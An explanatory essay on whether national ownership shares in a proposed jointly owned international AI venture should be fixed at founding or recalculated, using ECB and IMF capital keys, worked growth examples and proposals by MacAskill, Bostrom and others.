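# Should national shares in a global AI venture be fixed or recalculated as AI reshapes economies?

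## What an ownership key is and what it leaves open about time

An ownership key is a formula that divides an organisation among the states that own it. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro, has such a key, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, has something close to one. Several writers have proposed that states should develop advanced AI through a venture that they would finance and own together, and that would sell what it built. Its members would need a key too, and would have to decide whether to compute it once, when the venture starts, or recompute it as AI changes their economies.

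No global AI venture with national shares exists, so evidence about an ownership key for one has to come from proposals, arithmetic, economic models, and the record of bodies like the ECB and the IMF.

Economists use the term transformative AI for the kind of AI that would make the choice between fixed and recalculated shares matter. The term concerns economic effects more than abilities, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) points out that AI could have such effects without ever fully matching human cognition. *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes a technology that could bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but faster and wider. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate, according to Wladawsky-Berger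 (2025). Productivity that used to grow by 1% a year, and so doubled in 70 years, would then double in 14 to 23. But average growth can pass that threshold while most of the growth takes place in one country, and a key based on economic size reflects that unevenness.

### The formula and what goes into it

In its simplest form a key adds up a member's fractions of a few totals, each with a weight:

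share of member *i* = *w*₁ × (GDP of *i* ÷ combined GDP) + *w*₂ × (population of *i* ÷ combined population) + …

The weights sum to 1, so the shares sum to 100%. A member with 30% of the members' combined gross domestic product (GDP) and 10% of their population would own 30% of the venture under a GDP key, which puts all the weight on GDP. It would own 20% if GDP and population were weighted equally. A contribution key is based instead on the capital that members have paid in so far, so a member that has paid $30 billion out of a total of $200 billion owns 15%.

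The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) sets each national central bank's weighting in the ECB's capital at half its country's share of the Union's population plus half its share of the Union's GDP. The ECB's *Capital subscription* (2026) lists weightings ranging from 21.77% for Germany's Bundesbank to 0.11% for the central bank of Malta. The IMF's formula gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness 30%, economic variability 15% and international reserves 5%, then raises the result to the power of 0.95. This exponent, called the "compression factor", narrows the spread, so a member whose raw figure is 200 times another's ends up with a share about 153 times as large.

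GDP is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period, whoever owns the producers. Gross national income (GNI) starts from GDP, adds the income residents earn abroad and subtracts the income foreigners earn inside the country. The difference could matter a good deal for AI. If an American company earns profits from a data centre in Ireland, those profits count towards Ireland's GDP and America's GNI. A state that expects to host foreign-owned data centres would therefore get a larger share from a key based on GDP, while a state whose companies own data centres abroad would get a larger share from one based on GNI.

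All these figures then need to be in one currency. Market exchange rates are the rates at which traders swap currencies. A purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the rate at which money buys the same amount of goods in both countries. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen, 2018) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies that a pound is worth two dollars. The two rates differ by a factor of between 2 and 4 for many emerging and developing countries, but are much closer for rich ones, so the choice of rate can change ownership shares substantially. Imagine a venture with two members, a rich one whose GDP is $3 trillion by either method and a poorer one whose GDP is $1 trillion at market rates and $3 trillion at PPP. Under a GDP key, the poorer member's share is 25% at market rates and 50% at PPP. The IMF's compromise, which gives market rates a weight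 of 60% and PPP 40%, would make it 35%.

The choice between market and PPP rates also affects how a key changes over time. Market rates are volatile, so a currency crisis could shift shares in the venture even if no member's output had changed. PPP rates are steadier, but Callen notes that statisticians survey prices only at long intervals and have to estimate the rates for the years between. Those estimates would be least reliable when AI was changing prices quickly.

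### Profit, votes and the duty to pay

A share can entitle its holder to part of the profit and to votes, and it can oblige the holder to pay when the venture needs capital. Profits, votes and capital contributions need not all be divided by the same key.

The ECB's key determines how much capital each national central bank subscribes. The ECB sets aside up to 20% of its profit for reserves and distributes the rest in proportion to the capital each bank has paid up. On interest rates, governors take turns voting, with one vote each, and those from the five largest members get turns more often. Votes are weighted by capital only on a short list of financial questions, including the capital itself and the distribution of profit. The six central banks in the Union but outside the euro hold 17.25% of the key, but they pay up only 3.75% of their subscriptions and share in neither the ECB's profits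 nor its losses.

The IMF ties far more to one number, the member's quota. According to the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023), the quota determines the most a member must provide to the Fund, how much it can normally borrow and its share of any new issue of SDRs, the Fund's reserve asset. The quota is also the main source of a member's votes, although every member also gets an equal number of "basic votes". *IMF quotas* (2016), a chapter in a book on the Fund, attributes the erosion of the quota system to this arrangement and argues that a single system cannot serve four incompatible functions.

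An AI venture with a single key would meet the same difficulty. The poor states that most needed the profit would be least able to pay for a share of it, and a state that wanted only a say in safety decisions would also have to buy a claim on revenue. Separate keys would also let members decide for each purpose whether and when to recalculate shares. They could recalculate required contributions every few years to match each state's ability to pay, while keeping votes fixed.

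### Five choices about time

A formula needs data to produce shares, and members who agree on the formula may still disagree about which data to use and when to calculate the shares.

The members must first pick the founding date, because it determines the founding shares, which are the shares they hold on the day the venture starts. If they apply a GDP key before AI has changed much, the shares will roughly match today's distribution of economic weight. If they wait ten years, the same formula may give different shares because one member's economy has already outgrown the others.

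A key also depends on its base period, the past years whose data enter the calculation. For the ECB's first key, in 1998, the Statute prescribed population two years before the bank's founding and GDP over the five years before that, 1991 to 1995. The IMF averages GDP over three years and openness over five. Averaging keeps one unusual year from distorting the result, but it also makes the key out of date, especially when an economy grows fast. A five-year average lies about 6% below the latest year's figure if growth is 3% a year, and 28% below if growth is 20%. Delays in collecting statistics add to this lag. The quota data that the IMF (2025) published in September 2025 ended with 2023.

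The ECB recalculates its key every five years, and again whenever a central bank joins or leaves the system. Since 1999 the key has changed nine times, five on schedule and four because the membership changed. A new member reduces the other members' shares even if no economy has grown. When Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, Germany's share among the euro members fell from 26.63% to 26.32%.

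Who triggers a recalculation may matter more than how often it is due. The ECB's rule is self-executing, so a new key takes effect without a fresh vote on whether to have one. The European Commission supplies the data, and the adjusted shares apply from the first day of the following year. At the IMF, the formula only guides a negotiation. The governors review quotas at least every five years, but any change requires 85% of the total voting power, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent (IMF, 2023). Any state or group with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block a revision.

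The last element is the transfer price, which is what a member pays for the extra shares it gains in a recalculation. The European Union's Statute obliges the national central banks to transfer shares among themselves until their holdings match the new key, and leaves the terms to the ECB's Governing Council. In an AI venture, the terms could matter more than the percentages. Suppose the members have paid in $100 billion, the venture is now worth $1 trillion, and a recalculation moves five percentage points to one member. That member would owe the others $5 billion at the original price, or $50 billion at the current value. Paying the original price would give it $45 billion of the other members' gains. Paying the current value would leave every member's wealth unchanged and move only votes and future profit. The Statute addresses a version of this problem when a country adopts the euro.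 The country's central bank must pay up the rest of its capital and also contribute to the reserves that the ECB has built up, so that it does not get part of them for nothing.

### A proposal with percentages and no formula

The most concrete proposal so far for dividing an AI venture among countries is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the body through which states jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential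 to the supply of computer chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Holder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its equity |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their equity |
| States in good standing | 10% | Half in equal parts per state, half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | For sale in stages; only states get votes |

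A state is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without the venture's permission nor attacked its members. These states would divide their tenth half equally and half by population. If 150 states qualified, each would get only a thirtieth of a percentage point from the equal half, and a state with a tenth of the eligible population would get another half a point. MacAskill defends the American majority as feasible, since the United States already dominates in AI and the likeliest alternative is that it dominates without partners. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he grants that the split underrepresents most of the world's population. He has also grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

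In this plan too, a country's shares of the profit, votes and payments can differ. If the states in good standing pay nothing for their tenth and everyone else pays the same price per share, the United States bears 52/90 of the cost, or 58%, for 52% of the equity. That would be about $578 billion for the $1 trillion training run forecast in the Forethought note for the end of the decade on current trends. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, but that share could rise because companies that buy equity get none. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds that major decisions require. The proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to such decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

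The note is much less definite about time. Apart from the 5% distributed by population, MacAskill sets the percentages by judging what Washington would accept, so there is no calculation to repeat with newer data. The staged sale raises money for successive training runs without changing the founders' percentages. Changing those would require a treaty amendment, which counts as a major decision, and the United States could block any amendment by itself with its 52% of the votes. The treaty would be interim, though, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

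### Drift and lock-in

Suppose the members of a venture choose a GDP key and recalculate it, and one member, the leader, captures most of the growth from AI. Each recalculation then moves shares toward the leader. This drift could be large with growth on the scale that the term "transformative AI" implies. It would also defeat one of the main reasons for joining. States that expect to gain little from AI at home might buy into a venture to share in the gains made elsewhere, and drift would shrink their share just when it became valuable.

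The problem with a fixed key, which the members compute once, at founding, is lock-in. The founding shares persist after the conditions that justified them have changed. This protects members that fall behind, but it also protects early winners. An American share of 52% based on America's lead in AI would stay at 52% if another country took the lead, and a country that was poor at the start would keep a poor country's share after it had grown rich.

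The members could fix the shares and accept lock-in, or recompute them by formula, which allows drift. They could also treat the founding shares as provisional and renegotiate them later, when bargaining power may have shifted as much as GDP. Or they could recompute the shares under clauses that cap any one member's gain.

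## How GDP and contribution keys move when one economy pulls ahead

Suppose a venture starts with four members whose economies are the same size. Each has 25% of the members' combined GDP and owns 25% of the venture. One member's economy then grows 20% a year while the other three grow 3%. These rates are illustrative, not a prediction of how AI will affect growth. A smaller gap would shift GDP shares in the same direction, but more slowly.

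### The GDP key

If the members recompute a GDP key every year, only relative growth matters. The leader's GDP rises by a factor of 1.20 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.165, each year compared with that of any other member. After *t* years, then:

leader's share = 1.165ᵗ ÷ (1.165ᵗ + 3)

The leader's share reaches about 42% after five years and 61% after ten, by which time each of the others has fallen to 13%. It passes 50% early in the eighth year. The leader's share grows fastest around then, by almost four percentage points a year, and then more slowly because the others have less share left to lose. After 20 years it would be 88%. If the leader's economy grew at 8% a year instead of 20%, its share would take 32 years rather than ten to reach 61%.

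The choice of formula can slow the rise in the leader's share a good deal. If the members averaged GDP over the latest five years, as the EU did for the ECB's first key, the leader would hold 54% after ten years. If they gave half the weight to population, as the ECB's key does, it would hold 43%, assuming the four populations stayed equal.

### The contribution key

A contribution key moves only when members pay in new capital. Suppose four members each put in 25 units of founding capital. The venture then calls for another 10 units a year for ten years, and the members split each call in proportion to their current GDP. The leader pays 2.8 units of the first call and 6.1 of the tenth. By then it has paid 69 of the 200 units, so it owns 34%, a share it reached in three years under the GDP key.

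The result changes if the venture's funding needs keep growing. If the first call is again 10 units but each later call is twice the one before, the tenth call is 5,120 units and the leader's share after ten years is 57%.

| Key | Leader's share at founding | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Contribution key, 10 units a year | 25% | 28% | 34% |
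| Contribution key, calls double each year | 25% | 35% | 57% |
| GDP key | 25% | 42% | 61% |

Rising capital needs speed up drift because a contribution key is a weighted average of past payments. After each call:

new share = (1 − λ) × old share + λ × share of the latest call

Here λ is the latest call divided by all the capital paid in, including that call. With level calls, λ falls from 9% in the first year to 5% in the tenth, because each call is added to a larger stock of capital. With doubling calls, it rises from 9% to 50% over the same period. By the tenth year, the founding capital, which the members shared equally, is less than 1% of the total, and about half of the total is paid in that year, when the leader has 61% of GDP. A contribution key with doubling calls therefore behaves much like a GDP key with a delay of about a year.

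Calls can double every year for ten years only if they start very small, because the tenth is 512 times the first while the members' combined GDP grows only 2.4-fold. If the four economies together were worth $60 trillion at founding, a first call of $3 billion would lead to a tenth of about $1.5 trillion, or 1% of their GDP by then. Existing proposals contain figures near both ends of that range. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for a European AI laboratory loosely modelled on the physics centre near Geneva, estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion. The Forethought note proposes training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which could take the cost of a single run well beyond the note's forecast of $1 trillion. A venture that grew from the European figure to the Forethought one would raise nearly all its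 capital in its later years.

But the venture might not have to raise that capital from its members. Retained profit belongs to members in proportion to the shares they already hold, so growth financed from it doesn't change the key. Drift comes from new money that members contribute, and a venture that had to pay for giant training runs before it earned much would need a lot of that money.

The members could also stop the drift by splitting each call according to existing shares instead of GDP, as the founders in the Forethought plan would. In the running example, however, each slow member would then pay 25% of the tenth call with only 13% of the combined GDP, while the leader would pay 25% with 61%. Relative to GDP, each slow member would pay 4.6 times as much as the leader. The shares would stay constant only as long as the slow members could keep paying.

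Under a contribution key, money paid late also buys as large a share as the same amount paid early. This favors the leader, which pays a larger part of the late money than of the early money. The members could instead issue new shares at their current value. If that value rose 20% a year, the leader would finish with 29% instead of 34% if calls for money stayed level, and with 54% instead of 57% if they kept doubling. The reduction is smaller with doubling calls because so much of the money comes at the end.

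Shares based on contributions can also move away from the early leader. Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used the satellites. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the United States dominated at first and other countries gradually gained power. The same could happen in an AI venture if use of its products spread faster than the ability to build them. Petropoulos and his co-authors want only part of each country's voting power to depend on its investment, which would reduce shifts both toward and away from the early leader.

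### Passing divergence on and adding to it

Under a GDP key, a leader's ownership of the venture rises from 25% to 61% when its share of the members' combined output does. Its economy would produce 61% of that output even if the venture did not exist, so it matters whether the key makes the members' incomes more unequal than their economies already are.

Let the venture's profit be one fifth of the members' total income, and let the other four fifths follow domestic output:

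leader's share of income = 0.8 × its share of output + 0.2 × its share of the venture

After ten years the leader has 60.6% of output. With fixed equal shares it receives 0.8 × 60.6% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 53% of all income, compared with 61% under the GDP key. The other three together receive 47% with fixed shares and 39% with the GDP key, so fixed shares make them about 18% better off. That gain would grow with the venture's profit, from less than 5% if profit were a twentieth of all income to 45% if it were half.

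Under the GDP key, the leader's share of income equals its share of output whatever the size of the profit, so the key leaves the divergence between the economies unchanged. Fixed shares reduce the divergence, as does any key that lags behind GDP. Under the contribution key, the leader would receive 55% of income if calls for contributions stayed level and 60% if they doubled.

The GDP key is therefore concentrating compared with fixed shares, which would protect slower-growing members, but it adds nothing to the inequality that would exist without a venture. If profit grows in step with the members' combined GDP, a slow member's dividend grows 3% a year under the GDP key, as fast as its own economy. With a fixed quarter of the profit, its dividend would grow almost 10% a year, because the leader by then accounts for three fifths of the combined economy.

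A formula could amplify divergence by itself if it were more than proportional, for instance if it raised GDP to a power above 1 before calculating shares. The IMF's exponent of 0.95 is below 1, so it would reduce the leader's share from 61% to 59%. A proportional key can widen the gap between the economies only if something else makes the leader's larger share increase its growth.

### How a larger share could produce more growth

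Reinvesting dividends doesn't automatically widen the gap between the leader and the other members. If the venture's profit is a fifth of members' total income, it equals a quarter of their domestic output, so a GDP key gives each member a dividend worth 25% of its own GDP. If every member invests the same fraction of its dividend at home and earns the same return, their growth rates all rise by the same number of percentage points, and the leader pulls ahead no faster than before.

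The leader does pull further ahead if its economy makes better use of the money. Suppose each member invests half its dividend at home, and 100 units of investment add 10 units to yearly output in the slow economies but 40 in the leader's. The leader's growth then rises from 20% to 25% and the others' from 3% to 4.25%. After ten years the leader has 67% of GDP, and so 67% of the venture, instead of 61%. Both returns are invented, but it is reasonable to expect the leader's to be higher, because the leader is by definition the economy where AI adds most. With fixed shares, reinvestment would partly favour the slow members, because by the tenth year a quarter of the profit would be worth 48% of GDP to each of them and only 10% to the leader.

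Votes can have a stronger effect, because a majority can decide the whole outcome. From the eighth year on, the leader in the example can win any simple-majority vote alone. If such votes settle where the venture builds its data centres, the leader could win all the new sites with 61% of the shares. Suppose the venture invests 5% of the members' combined GDP in computing capacity each year. If this investment were divided by shares, each member would receive an amount worth 5% of its own GDP. If the leader took all of it, it would receive more than 8% of its GDP and the others would receive nothing.

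Both blueprints seem designed with this danger in mind. The Forethought plan places half the computing capacity in the United States by treaty, close to the American share of 52%, so that ordinary votes could not move it. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with significant influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. They would limit national representatives to high-level strategy and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. Neither institution exists yet, and it is hard to say whether these rules would hold once a site was worth several points of GDP.

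Funding rules can determine where facilities are built, even without a vote. The European Union is preparing to co-finance very large AI data centres called "gigafactories". The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) says member states are expected to commit, before the selection begins, to paying their share of any gigafactory chosen on their own territory. Other participants must also at least match certain additional funds from the EU budget. Such rules make it harder for a government with little to spend to host a site. In a global venture, they would favour the leading economy, whose tax revenue would be growing fastest, even if every member had one vote.

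Awarding contracts in proportion to existing computing capacity would give the United States almost three times as much work as dividing them by GDP. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Bostrom puts the American share of world GDP at 26%. In the Forethought plan, the venture would contract development out to one or more companies, and the plan's three examples (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or have an American parent. Contracts could favor the leading economy even if they weren't tied to shares, but a leader with most of the votes would be well placed to direct them.

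Taxes are a simpler way for a host to receive more than its share. Bostrom notes that tax revenue from a company goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated. If the leader hosted the venture as an ordinary company and taxed its profit at 20% before the rest went to shareholders, a 25% holding would bring it 40% of the profit. It would receive 68% if it held 61% of the shares, as it would under the GDP key. Other states would have good reason to ask for a tax exemption for the venture before arguing about the last few percentage points of the key.

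### Feedback through GDP and GNI

Since dividends from abroad enter GNI but not GDP, only a key based on GNI takes account of what the venture pays its members. With profit at a fifth of all income, and shares recomputed every year from income that includes dividends at the previous year's shares, the GNI key works like this:

new share = 0.8 × share of output + 0.2 × previous share

In the running example, this loop between ownership and income slightly slows the concentration of shares. The slower-growing members' earlier shares were larger than their present weight in the economy, and the dividends on those shares count in their favour at the next recalculation. The leader's share reaches 60% after ten years instead of 61%. If profit made up half of all income, it would reach 57%. Because the loop helps preserve the earlier distribution, it would also help a former leader keep its share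 after its economy had fallen behind.

The comparison changes if the venture's own profit counts as part of one member's GDP. Suppose all the data centres are in the leader's territory and its statisticians record the venture's whole profit as domestic production. Ordinary output is four fifths of the total and the venture's profit is the remaining fifth. The leader's measured GDP would include 60.6% of the ordinary output and all of the profit, so a GDP key would give it 68% of the venture. In effect, the other members' profit would increase the leader's claim on future profit, which a GNI key avoids.

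The size of the problem would depend on the venture's legal form. National accountants usually treat an international organisation as outside its host's economy, but they would count the companies it hired. Members that wanted a GDP key could subtract the venture's profit from the GDP figures before computing the shares, but they would have to agree on where the profit arose.

### Shares that members can sell

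So far ownership has changed only when members recomputed a key or paid in capital. If owners can trade their shares, ownership can change without either. Bostrom's paper describes such an arrangement, open global investment, in which one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and people, funds and governments worldwide can buy their stock. Unlike the ventures discussed so far, these companies would not have to be owned by states, but a state-owned venture with freely tradable shares would behave in much the same way.

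Bostrom thinks the model is close to how companies already develop AI. He offers it without great conviction, as an option to compare with others. It appeals to him mainly because it relies on property rights, which courts already protect, instead of a new treaty. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Private investors and existing state funds could supply the money, so governments would not need to finance everything from their budgets, as they might have to in a body like Intelsat.

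Members in such a market don't have to keep their founding shares. Suppose the four members in the running example trade so that their stock stays in proportion to the size of their economies. After ten years the leader's stake will have risen from 25% to 61%. The GDP key produces the same change by rule, but here the leader has to buy the stock from the others. If the company is worth $1 trillion throughout, the leader pays them about $356 billion in cash for 35.6 percentage points.

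If members can trade their shares, ownership need not follow GDP. A small state with a large investment fund could own far more than its economic weight, and a state in a budget crisis might sell everything. Under a GDP key, a country that recovers gets its share back at the next recalculation, but in a market it has to buy the shares back at the current price, which could be many times what it sold them for. Trading is therefore riskier for poor members than it looks from the cash they receive, particularly if they have to sell before the value of the technology is clear.

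Votes can move separately from profit. Bostrom describes, for example, three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, with equal rights to profit. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and the founders could receive the third. Someone who held 1% of all the shares, in the 1,000-vote class, would have about 91% of the votes if the remaining shares carried one vote each. Trade in ordinary shares could then shift most of the profit from one country to another without changing who controlled the company. Bostrom wants both profit and votes to be widely held and mentions a possible limit on what any single country may own. The host government might restrict foreigners further on security grounds. American authorities can already block foreign purchases of important stakes in defence companies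 or limit the voting rights that come with them.

Bostrom concedes that the ability to buy shares is very unequal. People in poor countries would have little influence per person, though governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on their behalf. He argues that the realistic alternatives are worse, and compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same) to almost 1 (one person owns everything). It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90–0.92 for stocks. If the United States nationalised AI development and every American had an equal stake, it would be 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing.

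That comparison supports open investment over an American monopoly, but it provides little evidence about drift because it uses today's distribution of wealth. AI profits would change that distribution by making existing shareholders richer and better able to buy more. The comparison also leaves out a venture owned by many states, which could be more equal than either open investment or an American monopoly. Bostrom's doubts about international projects concern whether governments would agree to them in time and keep their technology secret.

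Bostrom also considers that the exact shares might hardly matter. If AI created astronomical wealth, a tiny holding or a modest gift from one generous owner might meet almost any material need, so a fall from 25% to 13% would be no cause for worry. He does not rely on this argument, because the wealth may never appear and many people and states care about their position relative to others. The argument would also do little to reassure governments still waiting for the wealth.

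Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected to the model in a comment under Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong. He argued that it legitimises a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who he thinks have made a global catastrophe more likely. He had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, and by August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. A state that bought in at the later price would have paid 170 times as much for the same percentage, and most of the difference would have made earlier shareholders richer.

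In reply, Bostrom questioned whether AI investors should face a different standard from everyone else in a market economy, where rewards seldom depend on how an investment affects the risk of catastrophe. He argued for a presumption against retroactively taking property from people who had followed the existing rules, and suggested that praise and blame might be better ways to express disapproval. He said governments could also tax very large gains, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on income or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP, although a tax close to 100% would be confiscation and would break the model.

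The reply is stronger on confiscation than on the windfall. A $10 million investment in Anthropic at the $1 billion valuation would have been worth about $1.7 billion at the later one, before dilution by new shares. The investor would owe nothing under a tax that started at $1 trillion. A much lower threshold would tax such gains and still be compatible with open investment. Another commenter wanted to make massive dilution or redistribution of existing holdings a condition of the scheme. That would reduce the windfall but also weaken the confidence in property rights that Bostrom relies on to attract foreign owners.

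## The case for fixing shares at founding

Fixed shares can insure states against falling behind in AI. If members sign before anyone knows which economy will pull ahead, each accepts a smaller payout if it leads in exchange for a larger one if it falls behind.

Suppose two countries with equal economies set up a venture together. AI will leave one with a national income of 160 and the other with 40, and each is equally likely to be the richer one. The venture will earn a profit of 100 in either case. If each country owns a fixed half, the richer one ends with 210 and the poorer one with 90. If shares are recalculated in proportion to GDP, the richer country receives 80% of the profit, so it ends with 240 and the poorer one with 60.

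Both keys give a country an average income of 150, but the GDP key is riskier. Economists often model risk aversion with logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of income adds the same benefit however rich a country already is. A country would then value an even chance of two incomes as much as a guaranteed income equal to the square root of their product. That guaranteed income is √(240 × 60) = 120 under the GDP key and √(210 × 90), or about 137, under fixed half shares. A country that did not know whether it would win would therefore value the fixed shares about 15% more.

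The benefit of fixed shares depends on how much the venture earns. If the profit were 10 instead of 100, fixed halves would be worth 86 and the GDP key 84.

Fixed shares also give countries less reason to race than the GDP key does. A country with a fixed half gains 120 by winning rather than losing, the same as without a venture, but under the GDP key it gains 180. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals that may each deploy AGI too early for fear that the other will do so first. If they share the prize equally, that motive disappears, and each weighs the likely gain against the chance that the system does not pursue the goals its makers intended. A venture would share only its own profit, though, so the gap between the two national incomes would remain, and so would some of the motive to race.

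### Other reasons to keep shares fixed

A state that gives up its own frontier AI programme in return for shares needs those shares to keep their size. Under the Forethought plan, members stop training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill suggests that other countries could press the United States to accept such a project by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". They would lose much of this leverage by joining, because a country that has closed its programme cannot easily restart it years later. In the earlier four-member example, a GDP key would cut such a country's share from 25% to 13% in ten years, while a fixed key would keep it at 25% if the leader honoured the agreement.

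Fixed shares also make planning easier. A government that borrows to pay for its founding capital needs to know roughly what the investment will earn. If it holds a fixed quarter of the venture, it has to forecast only the venture's profit, whereas under a GDP key it also has to forecast the growth of every other member. If the venture earned 100 a year, a slow-growing member in the four-member example would collect 250 over ten years with fixed shares and only 187 under the GDP key. Being paid current value for the shares it gave up would compensate that member, but its government would still not know in advance how many it would have to sell.

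Once shares are fixed, members also cannot gain by altering their statistics, so the temptation arises only before founding. If shares were recalculated from GDP, the loser in the two-country example could raise its share from 20% to 21.6% by reporting a GDP of 44 instead of 40. That would bring it an extra 1.6, or 4% of its national income. The winner would have a similar motive to inflate its GDP.

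### Where the insurance idea comes from

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the underlying reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" describes people choosing rules for later group decisions without knowing whether they will be on the winning side. Since they can't tell which rules would favour them, self-interest leads them to choose rules that suit an average participant.

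Another chapter, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, applies this reasoning to income. Extra money is worth more to people in bad times than in good ones, so they would like insurance that takes some of their income when they do well and adds to it when they do badly. Private companies may be unable to sell it, partly because customers could increase their claims by changing their behavior, so people might agree to provide it collectively. But they would have reason to write its terms into a constitution, because a majority voting on redistribution later might take far more than the insurance required.

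Buchanan and Tullock describe two hunters who agree before a hunt how to divide the catch. Without that agreement, the one who caught more would probably credit his own skill and refuse to share as much. A government whose companies had won the AI race might well reason the same way.

By itself, the insurance argument supports going beyond fixed shares to a key that gives the loser more. If the loser in the two-country example received 80 of the profit, the countries would end with 180 and 120, a gamble worth 147. But such a key would reward states for reporting small economies, or even for keeping them small, and this kind of behaviour makes private income insurance hard to sell. A fixed half avoids the problem because a country's share doesn't depend on how it behaves.

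The economist Robert Shiller proposed that countries share the risk through financial markets instead. In *Aggregate Income Risks and Hedging Mechanisms* (1995), he estimated that the returns on permanent claims to a country's income would vary about as much as stock returns, and found that existing markets might offer very little protection against that risk. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills* (2013), he suggested that governments sell securities that each pay a trillionth of GDP every year. An American one would have paid $15.09 in his example year.

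If the two countries in the example sold each other claims on half their national incomes and also split the venture equally, both would end with 150 whoever won. No market in such claims exists on the scale AI would require. Shiller himself warns of bubbles and panics, and *Macro markets and financial security* lists start-up costs and contract enforcement among the obstacles. Enforcement would be especially hard after an AI boom, when the winning government would owe foreigners a large part of its country's income. Shares in a venture offer less protection than such claims, but their payments come from profit that the members already own together.

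### How much the founders already know

Insurance works only if the members agree before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this point to the United States and China. A guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives is worth more than a 20% chance of everything. Both countries could therefore gain by agreeing in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to agree.

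Buchanan and Tullock accept a similar limit, writing that their theory has little relevance where one group already holds a clear advantage and expects to keep it. Both countries can still prefer fixed shares to a GDP key when the odds are uneven, because the founders can give the likely winner a larger fixed share. The table shows which fixed shares both would prefer, again assuming national incomes of 160 and 40, a profit of 100 and logarithmic utility.

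| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's fixed share that both countries prefer to a GDP key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34–66% |
| 80% | 54–76% |
| 95% | 72–79% |
| 100% | None |

A country with an 80% chance of winning would reject an equal split but accept a 55% share. The other country's prospects would still be worth 101, instead of 79 under the GDP key. As the favourite's chance approaches 100%, the range of shares both countries would accept narrows to the 80% that the favourite would get under a GDP key anyway.

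*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a treaty to restrain AI development. A side with an 80% chance of winning the race might still gain by joining, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks the race is to end in catastrophe. If it would not gain, the side that is behind could offer concessions. In a jointly owned venture, a few extra points of equity might be enough to persuade the leading side to join.

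How confident the favourite should be in late 2026 depends partly on how one measures its lead. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence found the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", according to MeriTalk (2026). The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

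The lead looks larger when measured in time. On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. These figures do not necessarily conflict with the percentages, because a few per cent can represent months of work. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and China's DeepSeek-V3.2 came out two weeks apart in late 2025 with index scores of 154 and 145, a difference of about 6%.

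The United States is much further ahead in computing power, with roughly three quarters of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that in 2026 the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia.

Recalculating shares by GDP would reward the country whose economy grew most, which might not be the one with the best models. The analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from manufacturing to health care, and are not aiming for AGI. If wide use matters more than having the best model, China could trail in research and still gain more.

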